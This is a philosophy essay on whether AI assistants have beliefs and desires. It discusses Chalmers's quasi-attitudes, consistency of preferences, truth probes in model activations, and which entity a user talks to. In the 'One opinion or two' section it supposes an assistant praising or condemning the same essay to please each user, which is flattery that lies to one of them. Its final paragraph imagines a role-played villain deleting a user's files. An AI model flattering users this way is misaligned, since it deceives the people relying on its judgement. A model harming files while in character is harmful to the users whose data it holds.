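In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers suggests a way to discuss what assistants think without settling whether they think. He calls them "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". According to a passage that Congdon quotes, a system has a quasi-belief that p if we can use an appropriate scheme to interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. An interpretivist would define belief itself the same way, but Chalmers is only defining a new word. He notes that most philosophers don't think being interpretable in the right way is enough for belief.

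The term "quasi-believes" is useful in practice because it helps us predict what an assistant will do without first deciding whether it has a mind. If an assistant quasi-believes that it is writing a program for Linux, for example, we can predict which commands it will use.

Quasi-beliefs are easy to have, as Chalmers admits. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain layout and quasi-desires to cover the floor. It has these states by definition, so the liberality objection doesn't apply to quasi-belief. But using quasi-belief to defend interpretivism would concede the objection, because interpretivism is a claim about belief. Chalmers isn't trying to defend interpretivism, so this doesn't weaken his position.

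People have quasi-beliefs too. If people also have beliefs and the vacuum cleaner doesn't, people must have something that the cleaner lacks, and the concept of quasi-belief doesn't settle what it is. Some suggest that people meet a rationality threshold or a constraint on internal representation, and some philosophers would add consciousness. Dennett would say that the cleaner's set of quasi-beliefs is too small and too simple for it to count as a believer.

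The phrase "an appropriate scheme of interpretation" also brings back the problem of indeterminacy. If every scheme that fits a person's choices were appropriate, the woman with the umbrella would quasi-believe both that the probability of rain was 1/2 and that it was 1/4. This is less troubling than the same result about belief, because we are not firmly convinced that there is only one right answer about what someone quasi-believes.

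Some critics think that talk of quasi-attitudes achieves too little. Congdon objects that even ELIZA would quasi-desire to know more about its user. That depends on the scheme, since ELIZA would fail the test that Lederman and Mahowald use. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretivism ascribes mental states to language models too freely, and that explanations in terms of quasi-attitudes are hollow. Such explanations may also distract us from states of these systems that resemble nothing in human psychology.

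DeVita would replace them with diagrams that don't use psychological terms. In a "B-state", for example, a system takes a query, consults its information and gives an output with an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how certain it is. But a weather website that answers "Will it rain?" with "Yes, 70 per cent" is also in a B-state, so the diagrams apply at least as widely as quasi-beliefs. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, allows that a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. He calls these "generalized propositional attitudes" and leaves open whether they are attitudes in the ordinary sense.

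### Consistent answers and the order of the options

To meet a rationality threshold, an assistant would need beliefs and preferences that fit together across questions and lead to suitable actions, so being easy to interpret in a single exchange would not be enough.

Suppose we ask an assistant whether it would rather write a letter or a poem, a poem or a quiz, and a letter or a quiz. There are eight possible sets of answers, and six rank the three tasks consistently. An assistant that answered at random would therefore seem consistent three times out of four. With ten tasks there are 45 pairs, and random answers would be consistent only about once in ten million attempts. Consistent answers on a long test are therefore much better evidence that the assistant isn't answering at random.

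A consistent ranking doesn't show that the assistant has preferences. An assistant might always choose whichever task we mention first. If we always mention the tasks in alphabetical order, it will choose the letter over the poem, the poem over the quiz and the letter over the quiz. Its ranking will be consistent however many tasks we add. If we reverse the order, its ranking will reverse too but remain just as consistent. We would discover that its choices depend on the order only by asking the same questions in different ways.

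Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as perhaps the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires. They cite the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and others, who note that a slight change in how someone asks a question can make a model behave very differently. If so, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. Chalmers thinks the threat is limited, because people can interpret a system that has a core of consistent behaviour, even if it has no quasi-beliefs on subjects where it contradicts itself.

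Both could be right, each about different attitudes. An assistant may name Paris as the capital of France however we ask, but change its answer about whether it would rather write a letter or a poem when we reverse the order of the options. An interpretivist should then ascribe the belief about Paris but not a preference between the tasks. Some inconsistency is tolerable, as with the careless shopper, but if the answer depends entirely on the order of the options, the assistant doesn't prefer either task.

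### Games, programs and borrowed goals

What an assistant does may be better evidence than what it says it prefers. Although an assistant of this kind only produces text, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a person who could act only by typing could still have beliefs and desires. Typing is enough for playing games, and they discuss a study by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues in which models played the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other player, the responder, refuses, neither gets anything. The study's "ChatGPT-3" tended to offer more if it had previously been the responder. ChatGPT-4's offer didn't change, but it tended to demand less as the responder if it had previously been the proposer.

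Goldstein and Levinstein take such results to suggest that language models can use game theory to deal with other agents. But the results are hard to interpret. A player might offer more because she has learned how the other role feels, or because she expects a low offer to be refused. Or the earlier conversation might simply have changed the model's later replies, as a change of wording can.

Programs that write software provide stronger evidence. A coding agent may divide its goal into smaller ones, edit several files, run tests and try something else when the tests fail. These are different means to the same end, as Bennett's unity condition requires. A natural way to predict these actions is to ask what the agent believes about the files and what it is trying to achieve.

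Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless mention three reasons for caution. One is that the user supplies the agent's goals. For example, *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses an agent whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. This seems the weakest of the three reasons, because employees also get many of their goals from other people and still pursue them.

Another reason is that many agents start each session with no memory of the last, so they don't build up a lasting set of beliefs. But a person who forgot everything overnight would still have beliefs during the day. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a belief must be able to change in response to evidence. An assistant can meet that requirement within a conversation, for example by accepting a correction, even though its weights stay the same.

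The remaining and more serious reason for doubt is the philosopher Raphaël Millière's argument that current training gives models shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. The original training text, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's requests all influence what a model does, with no clear order of priority among them. If its apparent goals are only competing tendencies, an interpretivist has less reason to ascribe desires to it. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence about models' dispositions to act is inconclusive, and call for tests of whether models' strategies in games persist when the prompt changes.

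### One opinion or two

Suppose Ann shows an assistant an essay and says she is proud of it, and the assistant praises it. In another conversation, Ben shows the assistant the same essay and says he finds it weak, and the assistant agrees. Goldstein and Levinstein's two replies to the problem of instability interpret this differently. On one, each conversation involves a separate agent, and the two agents disagree about the essay. On the other, the assistant has a single opinion of the essay and a stable desire to please, so it is lying to Ann or to Ben. A sceptic would say the assistant has no opinion about the essay.

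An ideal interpreter can easily break this tie, because it knows what the assistant would say if nobody hinted at the answer, and what mark the assistant would give the essay in a pile of anonymous ones. If the assistant would consistently give a low mark, it was probably flattering Ann. If the mark would depend on irrelevant details of the request, the sceptic is probably right.

A harder tie concerns what the assistant's beliefs are about. When it tells Frankish that Balzac married in Berdychiv, it may believe this and want to inform him, or it may only want to produce suitable replies and believe that this sentence is one. Frankish concludes that language models have a limited range of attitudes and perform only one type of intentional action. Asking questions to which the true answer isn't the one the user expects may not break the tie, because if the assistant gives the true answer,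 we can still say that it considers true answers suitable.

A desire to give suitable replies becomes a less plausible explanation of an assistant's behavior when the assistant can act in more ways, just as alternative interpretations of Dennett's thermostat become less plausible when it can do more. A coding agent that believes a file is missing will search for the file, create it or change the program so that the file is no longer needed. We could explain all this by a desire for suitable replies only if we counted every useful change to a computer as part of a reply.

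### Looking for truth inside the model

An internal-representation constraint offers another way to find out what an assistant believes. Friedman and Duede set out four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2024 for counting a model's inner states as beliefs:

1. Accuracy: the states are generally true, so that their truth can explain the model's successes.
2. Coherence: they fit together, so a model that represents a sentence as true doesn't also represent its negation as true.
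3. Uniformity: the model represents truth in the same way in different subjects, such as geography and cooking.
4. Use: the states help to produce what the model says and does.

Researchers look for such states by training probes to tell true sentences from false ones using only the model's activations. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported some success, but Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes trained on affirmative sentences failed on sentences containing "not". Lennart Bürger and colleagues later found that models represent truth along two directions, one that tracks truth in general and another that reverses for negated sentences, which may explain the failure.

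A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could mislead a probe:

| Sentence | True? | General direction | Reversing direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Spain | No | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | No | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The two directions always agree in the affirmative sentences, so a probe trained only on those sentences can't distinguish between them. If the probe adds the two numbers, it will classify the affirmative sentences perfectly but won't separate true negated sentences from false ones. If it uses only the reversing direction, it will get every negated sentence wrong. Training it on both kinds of sentence lets it find the general direction.

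Friedman and Duede think that a model with an extra truth direction it rarely used would be very different from us. But in this example, the reversing direction only represents whether the sentence would be true without "not". A person also needs to know whether Paris is in Spain to judge whether it is not in Spain, so the extra direction may not be so strange.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that probes for truth in large models, when trained on one set of sentences, also worked on another, and that changing the activations could make a model treat a false statement as true. Friedman and Duede take these results to suggest that some states meet the conditions of accuracy and uniformity. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence about use unclear. Changing an activation may affect how a model classifies a sentence, but that does not show that the same state guides its advice or plans.

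A probe might also have found something other than truth, because the sentences that researchers label true are mostly ones that experts believe and that sound reasonable. A model could represent what experts believe without believing it, as a historian can know what medieval doctors thought about fevers. To rule this out, we would have to find out which representation the model relies on when it acts.

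### True, or true for now

Even a probe that perfectly detected what a model represents as true might not detect beliefs. Friedman and Duede's main objection is that the model might merely accept these claims without believing them, as a barrister accepts her client's innocence. Like beliefs, accepted claims can affect a model's predictions, appear in many subjects and fit together fairly well. To tell belief from acceptance, we have to see what happens when the stakes change, as with the construction firm that planned for a June opening.

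Suppose a café owner asks an assistant to plan next month's shifts on the assumption that a new oven will arrive on Monday. The assistant schedules a baker for Tuesday. She then asks whether she should promise a customer 300 loaves for Tuesday, and it advises her to wait until the oven arrives. The assistant accepted the delivery date for the schedule but apparently didn't believe it. A probe applied only while the model was writing the schedule might classify "The oven will arrive on Monday" as true.

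Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should study how models behave across many situations and use tools for examining the models' internals alongside such tests. Probes could still have an important role. We could apply the same probe during both of the owner's requests and see whether its result changed with the stakes. We would use the assistant's behaviour to interpret any change, and the probe might detect such a change in cases where the assistant's advice was ambiguous.

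Chalmers makes a related point about desires. A model may represent that banks often refuse loans to members of some group. It matters a great deal whether the model believes this happens or has it as a goal, and we can't tell which just by finding the proposition inside the model.

### Who is speaking?

Strohmaier's committees were two groups with the same members. A chat assistant presents the opposite difficulty, because one model can take part in millions of conversations at once. Congdon reports how Chalmers chooses between four candidates for the thing that a user talks to:

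| Candidate | Chalmers's assessment |
|---|---|
| The model | Its weights are only numbers and do nothing until a machine runs them |
| A particular machine | It serves many conversations, and one conversation can move between machines |
| A running copy of the model, spread over several machines | The user can change models in mid-conversation without seeming to lose the speaker |
| A thread, in which each step inherits the record of the conversation so far | This is the best candidate |

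*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping basket. Machines around the world may run the basket, but the customer has only one.

Frankish assumes that the believer is a physical copy of the model, but accepts that there may be a case for positing a separate agent in each chat session. Separate agents would explain why an assistant wants to win at chess in one conversation and to write poetry in another. They would also remove many contradictions, since two agents can disagree without either being irrational.

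This solution needs a limit, because a rationality threshold would exclude nothing if we could divide any system into as many agents as we needed to remove its contradictions. Dividing the assistant by thread is better justified because it follows how the system shares information. What a user says early in a conversation affects what the assistant says later in that conversation, but normally not what it says in others.

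Congdon objects that even threads may not be unified, because each word could come from a different model and the text could still be coherent. He suggests that if threads exist at all, they exist only at the level of single words. An interpretivist has good reason to reject such tiny agents, since one word isn't enough behaviour to interpret. And if the text stays coherent, the thread's attitudes may survive the changes of model. Suppose a user says that she is allergic to nuts, and a different model writes the next reply. It can still avoid recipes with nuts, because it has the record of what she said. But it may give a different answer from the previous model about whether a certain sauce contains nuts. The thread then keeps its belief about the user but changes its belief about the sauce.

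Characters are a harder problem than changes of model. Congdon points out that when a user tells an assistant to act as a villain, its apparent beliefs and desires immediately reverse. An actor playing Macbeth doesn't come to want the throne of Scotland, and we know this from how he behaves off stage. We can apply the same test to the assistant by asking it, within the same thread, to stop acting and give its own view. If it reliably returns to its earlier opinions, and avoids real harm even while speaking as the villain, we can ascribe those opinions to the thread and treat the villain's as pretence.

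The sceptic will answer that the helpful assistant is another character, which the model plays by default. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* quotes the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who adds that models and characters needn't match one to one, since several running models may produce one "friend" while also producing millions of other characters. But calling the assistant a character doesn't show that it has no attitudes. Macbeth's ambition has effects only through an actor or a reader, whereas the assistant's apparent desire to repair a program can lead to changes in the user's files. If the villain could also access those files and began deleting them, an interpretivist would have to take the villain's desires just as seriously.
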